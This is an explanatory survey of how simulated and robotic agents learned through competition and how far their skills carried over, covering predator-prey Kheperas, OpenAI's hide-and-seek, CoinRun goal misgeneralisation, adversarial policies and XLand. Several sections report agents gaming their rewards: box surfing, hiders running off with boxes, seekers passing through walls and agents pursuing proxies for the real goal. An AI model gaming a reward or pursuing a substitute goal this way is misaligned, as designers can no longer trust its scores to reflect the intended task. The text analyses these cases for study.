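On the physical robots, a contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 updates (about 35 seconds). The prey's score was the share of the 500 updates that it survived, averaged over its contests, and the predator's score was 1 minus the same average. A prey caught after 125 updates scored 0.25 in that contest, and the predator scored 0.75. The scores included no terms for walls, speed or seeing the opponent. Cliff and Miller had also scored the distance between the two agents, but Floreano and colleagues could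 not measure it exactly on real robots.

Floreano and colleagues report that this difference significantly affected what evolved. One likely reason is that a distance score favours predators that stay close to the prey, even if another tactic would catch more. A predator scored only on time can do well by waiting for the prey to come to it.

Efficient chasing and escaping emerged within a few generations. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, which describes the experiment with two mobile robots, lists obstacle avoidance, straight driving and visual tracking among the behaviours that appeared "without any effort in fitness design". Floreano and Mondada had needed a three-part fitness formula to get a Khepera to drive straight and avoid walls. Here the opponent supplied some of the selection pressure for these behaviours, since a prey stuck against a wall is easy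 to catch and a stuck predator catches nothing.

In early trials, the prey also exploited a weakness in the predator's camera, which refreshed its image more slowly in dim light. The researchers hung a lamp over the arena to stop this. The case is hard to call gaming, because taking advantage of an opponent's poor eyesight is a legitimate way to escape, but without the lamp the results would have depended partly on the room's lighting.

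### The cycle in the arena

To study evolution over many generations, Nolfi and Floreano moved to a simulator they had tested against the real robots. They evolved two populations of 100 robots for 100 generations and repeated this ten times with different starting genomes. They simplified the score to 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Each robot faced the best opponents from the ten previous generations, which should have made it harder to succeed with a trick that worked only against the latest opponents.

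In the Master Tournament, performance averaged over the ten runs did not rise, and robots from late generations did not reliably beat opponents from much earlier ones. Within a run, both sides sometimes improved for a while before performance dropped suddenly. Individual robots could still be effective, but the populations tended to lose good strategies instead of refining them.

When Nolfi and Floreano watched the best robots, they found that each side kept returning to the same two kinds of strategy.

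| | Prey stays still near a wall | Prey drives fast around the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator has the advantage | Prey has the advantage |
| Predator waits and attacks when the prey is near | Prey has the advantage | Predator has the advantage |

A chasing predator can catch prey that stay still, because they detect it late or not at all. Prey then evolve to keep moving, and the predator can't catch them because they are twice as fast as it is. Predators now do better by waiting for prey to pass close by. Prey are safest from a waiting predator if they stay still, but once they do, chasing works again and both populations return to their original strategies.

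Each strategy also has to be genetically close to the one it replaces. The predator's controller had only 32 numbers and the prey's 22, so a few mutations could probably turn a runner back into a hider. That made rediscovering an old strategy easier than finding a new one that worked against both kinds of opponent.

Cycling is neither clearly gaming nor clearly unfinished learning. The score rewarded beating recent opponents, and each generation did that without cheating. But more generations under the same conditions would not have produced the generally capable predator that a designer might want, because the score gave little credit for beating opponents that had disappeared.

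To reduce cycling, Nolfi and Floreano kept the best individuals from all earlier generations in a "Hall of Fame" and tested new robots against them. This reduced the tendency to cycle, but the robots were not necessarily better. In one experiment, ordinary co-evolution tended to outperform the Hall of Fame method. This may be because a robot that has to beat opponents from all earlier generations faces weaker pressure from the strongest current ones.

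A richer environment also made cycling less likely, and real arms races emerged in some conditions. Nolfi and Floreano found cases in which co-evolution solved problems that evolving a single population could not. So whether cycling occurred depended on the particular robots, sensors and surroundings.

They also question whether cycling is a failure for the robots. When opponents change quickly, a simple strategy that a few mutations can alter may serve a lineage better than a complicated one that works against every opponent. This is a reasonable explanation of the populations' behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to take one robot out of the experiment and use it, because that robot has stopped evolving.

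Floreano and colleagues also let the robots' controllers change during their lives, which could in principle help a predator adjust to the prey it met. Predators benefited from changes in a consistent direction, while prey tended to rely on unpredictable behaviour, as in the protean escape that interested Miller and Cliff.

The basic experiment gave similar performance and dynamics on physical robots, but some strategies from the simulator never appeared. Nolfi and Floreano attribute this to the greater noise of the real arena, which eliminated brittle solutions, as noise had in Reynolds's experiments with corridor followers. The cycling still occurred because all four strategies in the table work with imprecise sensors.

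### Predators that hunt in teams

When there are several predators, they also have to learn to work together. In *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks for a team of predators that had to capture prey. They evolved each predator's network in its own subpopulation and tested the networks as a team. This was more efficient and robust than evolving one central controller for the whole team.

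Biologists call hunting collaborative when predators take complementary roles, such as one lion chasing while another blocks the escape route. Many have assumed that this requires advanced cognition, including some understanding of what the other hunters intend. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui and colleagues tested whether simple reward learning could produce such hunting.

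The researchers trained one, two or three predators and one prey in a square, and gave each agent its own neural network. Every agent treated the others as part of the environment and learned only from reward. A predator gained 1 for a catch and lost 1 for leaving the square, and the prey lost 1 for being caught or leaving. They varied the predators' acceleration and whether a catch rewarded the whole team or only the predator that made it. Training lasted a million episodes of up to 30 seconds each.

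Predators that could accelerate as hard as the prey, or harder, succeeded in almost every episode even when alone, so they had little to gain from a partner. When their acceleration was 80% of the prey's, a lone predator rarely succeeded and each extra one helped. To check for teamwork, Tsutsui and colleagues compared the results with the success rate they would expect from independent hunters,

Pₙ = 1 − (1 − P₁)ⁿ,

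where P₁ is the success rate of one predator and n is the number of predators. If one succeeded 20% of the time, for instance, two independent hunters would succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The slow teams did much better than this formula predicted, except for pairs that did not share the reward.

The predator pairs that shared reward divided the work. One predator followed the prey, while the other stayed mostly in a few places and cut off its escape. The researchers mapped where each agent spent its time. With shared reward, the chaser's map correlated with the prey's at 0.65 and the blocker's at 0.01. Without sharing, both predators chased, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. This makes sense, because without sharing, a blocker earns nothing when its partner makes the catch.

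Three predators did about as well without sharing as with it. They sometimes trapped the prey between themselves and the edge of the square, so a team can look coordinated even when each member hunts for itself.

Tsutsui and colleagues also wrote simple rules by hand. The predator nearer the prey chased it, while the other waited near the top or bottom of the square until the prey came within a set distance. Predators following these rules behaved similarly to the trained pair. Together with the training results, this is good evidence that predators can divide roles without modelling a partner's intentions. It does not show how lions or chimpanzees divide roles, since animals could produce the same behaviour in a more complicated way.

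The predators' success against the prey they had trained with could have depended on that prey's habits, as it did for the Kheperas. So the researchers had ten men control the prey with a joystick. The men created situations unlike those in training, and a lone predator sometimes reacted oddly, for example by staying in one place. Teams of two and three rarely did this, and success again rose with the number of predators. The trained prey escaped more often than the men did. But an episode also counted as a success for the predators if the prey left the square, so some of their wins against the men may have resulted from slips of the joystick.

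## Hide-and-seek agents that learned to use boxes and ramps

The Khepera robots that chased each other in a bare arena kept returning to the same few strategies. In 2019 a team at OpenAI gave boxes and ramps to simulated pursuers and evaders, which could drag them around and lock them in place. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports that the agents went through six stages of strategy over hundreds of millions of games, although their reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom. The fifth stage surprised the team because it relied on a way of moving that they had not realised they had allowed.

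### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains fixed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes (at least three elongated) and two ramps. The layout changes from game to game. An agent is a sphere that can push itself in any direction, turn, grab the closest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only within a 135-degree cone ahead of it, and only if nothing blocks the view. It also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body.

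A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each later step, every hider earns 1 if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers earn the opposite. A hider's total from these rewards can range from −144 to 144. Agents also lose 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, as much as a hider loses by being seen rather than hidden for five steps. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

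Hiders earn nothing while they prepare, so they can learn to prepare only if later rewards count for enough. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so a point earned 96 steps later still counts for 83% of its value. With the factor of 0.99 that Randløv used for the balancing bicycle, the same point would count for 38%.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The agents trained by self-play, which is reinforcement learning against current or past copies of the same agent. They therefore started against unskilled opponents, which improved as they did. One neural network controlled every hider and seeker, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Giving each agent a separate network also led to all six stages but required more games.

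Self-play had already worked well in board games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, trained this way for 40 days. According to David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had developed over many centuries, then replaced some with its own.

Competing agents can create increasingly hard tasks for each other, which researchers call an autocurriculum. While hiders only run away, a seeker gains little by climbing a ramp. Once the hiders build forts, a seeker that can only chase loses a point at almost every step, so getting over a wall becomes valuable. The designers therefore did not have to set ramp-climbing as a task.

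As in earlier co-evolution experiments, researchers could not tell from the reward whether the agents were improving. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They also watched the games, because these figures didn't include where an object went or why.

### Six stages

The times in the table are approximate. The last is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the rest are from Baker and colleagues.

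| Stage | Games so far (millions) | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| Forts | 25 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside |
| Ramps | 100 | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
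| Surf defence | 458 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that ramp defence emerged after 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, so the boundaries between stages are not exact.

The hiders learned to defend against ramps only 10 million games after the seekers learned to use them, probably because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects. The seekers took another 270 million games to learn to surf. To surf, a seeker has to take a box to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, climb the ramp, move onto the box, grab it and ride in a useful direction. It gains nothing from the early steps unless it completes the rest.

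*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors. A player earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends at the first loss or draw. A player who chooses moves at random earns the reward on average once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 games when n is ten.

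The hiders also learned to share the work, often each bringing a box to the building site. When defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These increases are much smaller than the increases in team size, but some games had only three boxes.

Surf defence helped only partly, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Still, hiders that used it also locked the ramps and built a fort, so they could learn the new skill without giving up an earlier one. That may be one reason why these agents progressed while the Kheperas cycled between strategies, since a Khepera prey could not keep still and keep moving at the same time.

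### How a seeker can ride a box

Agents need a ramp to climb onto a box. The hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, which kept seekers from moving them. Seekers could still climb a locked ramp, so they could bring a box to it instead.

When an agent moves, the simulator applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground. Suppose an agent of mass m stands on a box of mass M and holds on to it. If the force is F and friction is negligible, the two accelerate together at

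a = F / (m + M).

A person standing on a crate can't move it across a floor this way. To push themselves forward, they have to push the crate backward, and the two forces cancel while they hold on to it. The simulated agent moves without pushing against anything, so no opposite force acts on the box.

Sims's twitching swimmers exploited errors in the calculation of their motion. In hide-and-seek, a seeker could surf even when the physics engine, MuJoCo, calculated the motion correctly, because the force that moved the seeker was unrealistic. The designers presumably chose this force as a simple way to move a sphere without legs or wheels.

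### What the progression depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less variety in the games. In every version except the last, agents and objects started in random places.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
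| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes, fixed starting places | None | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even when the teams and boxes did not vary, but they reached at most four without walls. In two versions with lone hiders and no walls, the hiders ran away with a box as a movable shield instead of building forts.

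One likely reason is that a wall makes the first fort easier to build. With a wall behind it, a hider can close itself in with two boxes, but in the open it has to surround itself within 96 steps. If no hiders build forts, seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps. The difficulty of building a fort in the open would also explain why teams of up to three hiders got further there than lone hiders. But the table doesn't include fixed walls, so it can't show whether the agents needed varied walls or just some walls.

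The team also tried a simpler arena, where the room stayed in one corner and only the doorways changed position. The agents went through four stages there. They couldn't lock ramps in this version, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them before blocking the doors.

Progress also depended on how much experience the network received in each update. The standard batch contained 64,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long. Halving it barely changed the number of games the agents needed to learn ramp defence, though training took longer. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they never learned it in the games allowed. In a small batch, the few successes with a new trick may be too rare to stand out from chance variation.

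A third condition was that the value network received information about the whole arena, including areas behind walls. This second network predicts how much reward an agent will go on to earn, and the algorithm compares the prediction with what happened to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value network to what the agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing. A hider in a fort may see the same four sides whether the seekers are far away or dragging a ramp towards the fort, so a value network with the hider's view would have to make the same prediction in both cases. The extra information did not give agents an unfair advantage in play, because they use the value network only in training.

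Training took far more games when the arena had too few elongated boxes or when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team.

### Repeating the experiment

Two groups that included researchers from Tsinghua University have reproduced the first four stages. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, ran OpenAI's arena, network and training settings on their own software for large-scale reinforcement learning. Their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster. The open-source systems they tried for comparison could not handle training at that scale. In an arena double the size, their agents took almost twice as long to reach the same stage with the same computing resources.

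Chen and colleagues halved the experience needed in the arena with the corner room by changing where games begin. Their program stores situations from earlier games and often starts new games from those in which the agents' predictions of reward are changing quickly or disagree with each other. When hiders were about to learn to build forts, many games started with them inside the room, near the box. When seekers were about to learn to use the ramp, many games started with a seeker near the walls. An agent then has to get only the last part of a long sequence right by chance. In the rock-paper-scissors example, learning the last round first makes the experience needed grow in proportion to n rather than 3ⁿ.

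The two groups describe four stages, ending with ramp defence, so their results support the first part of OpenAI's sequence but are not evidence about surfing.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed much more. Their agents could fly, so ramps were useless, and hiders had to block doors and windows with movable props. The researchers raised the difficulty by hand through four levels and rewarded hiders directly for closing an opening. They report that hiders learned to make a shelter in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI. However, OpenAI's figure counts games, and 25 million games of 240 steps come to 6 billion steps. The speeds are also hard to compare because OpenAI's hiders had no direct reward for closing openings and had to discover that shelter was useful. Kamal and colleagues'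 agents also found exploits. Some seekers passed through walls after a high-speed collision, and some hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the penalty for a crash.

Computing is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a rebuilt version of the game that runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. Simulating the 31.7 billion steps that OpenAI's agents needed to reach ramp defence would take less than five hours at that rate, not counting the learning itself.

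Later work has also studied hide-and-seek without boxes or ramps. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) presents a simulator in which up to 20 searchers look for hidden people, who can stay still, move at random or evade the searchers. Its intended uses include search and rescue.

### Runaway hiders and captive seekers

The penalty for leaving the arena fixed a case of specification gaming. Packt Hub reports that without it, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. A hider behind a box is out of sight, so it earns a point at every step.

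Other tricks relied on how the simulator handled contact between objects. According to Thor Benson's 2019 article for the news site Inverse, some hiders got rid of the ramps altogether by pushing them out through the outer walls at certain angles. Some seekers found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Baker and colleagues also tried games with food. In one, hiders could earn extra reward from food in the middle of the arena, but only while the whole team was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. In a harder version, each piece of food vanished when eaten and another appeared somewhere else in a central square, so the fort had to enclose the whole square. The hiders did this when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the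 food and built a small fort for themselves.

A third version had no reward for hiding. Three hiders protected 50 pieces of food from two seekers. For each piece the seekers collected, they gained 3 points and the hiders lost 3. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a huge fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move on their own, and walled them in with elongated boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out.

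The researchers tried several penalties for hiders that went near the walls. With no penalty, the hiders learned the trick twice as fast, and one of them stayed inside the trap with the seekers. With a penalty throughout the game, they learned it half as fast and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

Trapping the seekers is best described as an unexpected but valid solution. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort, but the aim was to keep the food safe, and trapping the seekers did that.

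### Is box surfing gaming?

The charge of cheating in Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* is hard to support for the seekers. Their aim was to see the hiders, and a surfing seeker sees them. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, which could collect points without racing, a seeker has to find somebody to earn points. The rules also let the hiders prevent surfing by locking the boxes.

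Besides good play, however, the researchers hoped that competition would produce skills that are physically realistic and relevant to people. Riding a box that moves without anything pushing it is neither realistic nor relevant. Baker and colleagues list surfing and the runaway hiders as exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment, and call them "unwanted behaviors". But Baker told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was exciting, and the paper counts surfing as one of its six stages.

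Surfing is therefore a valid way to win this game, but it is specification gaming if the aim is realistic tool use. If agents had been able to push themselves only when touching the ground, surfing would not have worked and hiders would not have needed to defend against it. The sequence would probably have ended with ramp defence, as the researchers had expected before surfing appeared. Four stages are still a notable result from a reward based on visibility, but the last two are weaker evidence that such sequences can continue in a realistic world.

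### Five tests of what the agents had learned

The trained agents coped well with small changes to the game. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two.

To find out whether the agents had learned anything of wider use, Baker and colleagues designed five tasks for a single agent with the same kinds of objects:

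- *Object counting.* The agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move left or right and disappear behind walls. Long afterwards, it has to report how many went left. The researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. If each direction is equally likely, always answering "three" is right 31% of the time.
- *Lock and return.* The agent has to find a box somewhere in six connected rooms, lock it and go back to its starting point. Locking the box earns 5 points and unlocking it loses 5, so repeating the two earns nothing.
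- *Sequential lock.* Four boxes lie in three rooms without doors, and the agent has to use ramps to get from room to room. The boxes can be locked only in a certain order, which the agent has to discover and remember.
- *Construction from blueprint.* The agent has to place boxes on one to four marked sites in an open room.
- *Shelter construction.* The agent has to build a shelter around a cylinder. At each step, the program sends 100 rays from the walls towards the cylinder and subtracts 0.001 points for each one that hits it.

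For the last four tasks, the researchers reset the final layer of the hide-and-seek network and continued training on the new task. They compared this network with one that started from random weights and one that had first trained on count-based exploration. Count-based exploration gives an agent a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a situation it has reached N times, so new situations earn the most.

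The hide-and-seek agents had a small advantage on lock and return, sequential lock, and construction from blueprint, where they learned faster and finished with higher scores. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. On shelter construction, they matched the final score of the network that started from random weights but took slightly longer to reach it, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Each result is an average over only three training runs, or six for the blueprint task, so small differences could be due to chance.

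Baker and colleagues then repeated the tests with agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, scores rose from stage to stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On object counting, agents from the chasing stage did extremely well, far better than any of the comparison networks, but agents from later stages had lost the ability. This may be because chasing requires keeping track of opponents that pass out of sight, which a hider in a locked fort has less need to do.

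On the two building tasks, agents that had only chased and run away did about as well as agents that had spent hundreds of millions of games moving boxes. So the advantage on the blueprint task can't have come from practice at building forts.

The researchers think pretraining helped on only some tasks because the agents' skills are hard to separate from the game in which they learned them. On the three tasks where it helped, they think the network reused general features, meaning its ways of representing where things are. To do better on the other two, it would have had to reuse a whole skill, which is much harder. OpenAI adds that the agents can move objects precisely enough to build a shelter during hide-and-seek, but can't apply that skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training. The researchers expect skills to carry over better if agents have to use them in more varied settings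 from the start.

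## How far the learned behaviour carries to new situations

Whether learned behaviour carries over depends on what has changed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes between new environments, new tasks and new bodies. In a chase or a contest, the opponent can also be new. Evolved Khepera controllers kept avoiding obstacles in new surroundings, but practice at building forts did not help OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents build a shelter in a different task.

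| What changes | Example | When success in training is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | An unfamiliar maze | When training drew many layouts at random from the same source |
| Body or physics | A heavier robot, a slippery floor | When training varied the body or the physics over a similar range |
| Opponent | A player with an unfamiliar style | When training included opponents with similar strategies |
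| Task | A different goal with familiar objects | When the agent practised many goals and can sense which one applies |

A training score is an agent's average performance over the situations it met in training. It is good evidence about new situations generated the same way, provided there were too many training situations to memorise, but it is no evidence about situations that could never have come up in training. Most of the agents in the classic cases had one body, one set of physical laws and one task, so their scores were evidence only about new layouts of a kind they had practised on.

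### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

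An agent that runs to the end of the level will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. The behaviour was not specification gaming, because the reward was correct and the agents scored badly on it once the coin had moved.

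To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some goal, and the other is that it came from a device following a fixed rule with no goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where each side is the probability of the path under that explanation. In a small grid world, where the researchers could calculate both, they tested a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position. The probability that it was pursuing a goal came out at 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, it was 0.07. In larger worlds the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

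Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the coin. The value network predicted the most reward beside the end wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy had been seeking the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 44.5% of the levels where it is placed at random, as in the 2023 test, it would lose only about 0.9% of the total reward (0.02 × 0.445). When the coin is always at the end, the reward is the same whether or not the agent seeks the coin.

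*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes repeating the experiment, this time letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level. The resulting agent found coins throughout the level. More variety was needed in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

Sometimes the training reward fits more than one goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice would have been a mistake, because the rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line.

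### Opponents that win by falling over

A learning opponent can search for situations that training missed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated humanoids that an earlier project had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

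The new blocker never stood up. It collapsed into contorted positions on the ground and made seemingly random movements, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original project's blocker, which ran and tackled normally.

The researchers suspected that seeing the blocker's body disrupted the runner's policy, so they tested a runner whose input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position.

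| | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Collapsing blocker | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against an ordinary opponent but almost always beat the one that collapsed. Blockers that lay motionless or moved at random won less than 1% of their games, so the collapsing blocker did not succeed just because its behaviour was unfamiliar. It had learned postures that worked against this particular runner.

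In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One trained wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of games against two other wrestlers, less often than ordinary opponents did. The method also worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the opponent's joints supply only 15 of the numbers that the victim's policy receives, compared with 24 for a humanoid. However, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that policies remain vulnerable in simple settings where they receive few numbers and can observe everything relevant.

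Further training against the collapsing blocker reduced that blocker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner that practised only against the collapsing blocker lost its ability to deal with the ordinary one. A runner that practised against both did better, though it still lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% before the extra training. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and found new blockers that won at least as often as the first. These physically blocked the runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

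The collapsing blocker's task was to stop the runner by any means, so it was not gaming its score. Its success shows a limit on what the runner had learned. Self-play had prepared the runner for competent opponents and also for motionless ones, but its training score did not show that a helpless-looking opponent could beat it.

### Training on billions of tasks

DeepMind used XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program generates the terrain, the objects and each player's goal, to test whether broader training produces broader skills. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built the goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives its goal as an input and earns a point for every step, out of 900, at which the goal is satisfied. One agent trained on 700,000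 different games, while another program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the 11,746 tasks that the researchers kept out of training, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for a person. Earning some reward was an easy standard to meet, because one point out of a possible 900 was enough.

On a set of hand-written tasks, XLand's agent averaged about 39% of the 900-point maximum without any practice. After 30 minutes of training on each task it reached 77%, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. Earlier training helped far more here than hide-and-seek training helped OpenAI's agents. The projects differed in too many ways to attribute this to the variety of training tasks alone, but XLand's agents had to pursue many goals with the same objects, so they could not tie every skill to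 one game.

The agents could play hide-and-seek, which was not among their training games. In one task, the target was on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. Some of this was luck, and the agents failed when they had to build several ramps. They also walked into a chasm they could not escape, a trap that no training world had contained.

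*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a successor called AdA that was designed to learn during the test. The team added hidden rules to XLand, for example that two objects vanish when they touch and a third appears. AdA gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its network weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts, so it can try a combination, see what happens and do better next time.

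The agent AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. Extra attempts improved its score in more than 80% of cases when it was tested on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It improved about as quickly as human players did on 30 hand-written tasks, although the players reported lag in the controls. One task that people could solve and AdA could not required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

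This project also tested the effect of variety by comparing networks of the same size trained on 200 million tasks and on 25 billion. Training on the larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, and the larger network gained more from it. All the test tasks were still in XLand, and the agent had the same body and controls as in training.

### New games, homes and robots

Recent agents start with knowledge from outside the simulator. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained a version of the company's Gemini language model to play video games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse (*SIMA 2*, 2025). In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types. Its predecessor, which was not built on Gemini, completed tasks of two types.

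These counts include every type of task the agent completed at least once, so they are not success rates. Gemini's training data also presumably included a lot of text about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, is a cleaner test. The agent did better than its predecessor there too. Both games are hard for beginners. On their first attempt, people with general gaming experience succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. General knowledge was not enough without practice at playing, since two Gemini models without game training succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

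The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, with another Gemini model scoring videos of its play. SIMA 2's scores rose past the threshold for success on a whole set of tasks. But Gemini's scores were both the reward and the measure of improvement, so they are not enough on their own to rule out specification gaming.

Physical robots have made similar progress with new layouts. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 controller in 30 homes that its humanoid had never entered. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. Without pretraining on records of human behaviour, the same controller succeeded in 9%. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly completed the task or if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*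 explains that it had already learned to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels elsewhere.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) used a general model for planning instead. It connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place and opening a drawer. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot sorted coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and fetched medicine that was out of view when the request came. The new task required a new sequence of skills, but no new movements.

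Transfer to a new body is usually harder, because the same command can produce a different movement. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents a controller that the company says works on robots and tasks absent from its training. The claim covers robots with two arms and parallel grippers, which differ from each other much less than a wheeled robot differs from a walking one.

### What a clumsy start predicts

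Almost every agent that starts from random weights is clumsy at first, so clumsiness alone is a poor predictor of how good it will become. One of XLand's hand-written tasks rewarded the agent whenever a sphere on a slope was neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. An agent from the fourth of five rounds of training lifted the sphere and dropped it, which earned reward briefly, while the sphere fell. An agent from the fifth round threw the sphere up the slope and often pinned it against a wall with its body for the rest of the episode. This was the intended solution, and it earned more reward than the drops, which had looked like a loophole.

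A lack of early progress is more informative than early progress, since simulated walkers that got stuck early often stayed stuck. XLand's agents learned nothing useful when the researchers removed both the selection of suitable tasks and a reward for early exploration.

Early learning can also do lasting harm. In the AdA project, one network trained for 25 billion steps, and a new network of the same size then imitated it before learning on its own. The second network ended up performing much better, even when the first network's training steps were added to its total. The first network had apparently learned ways of representing the world that later training did not undo.

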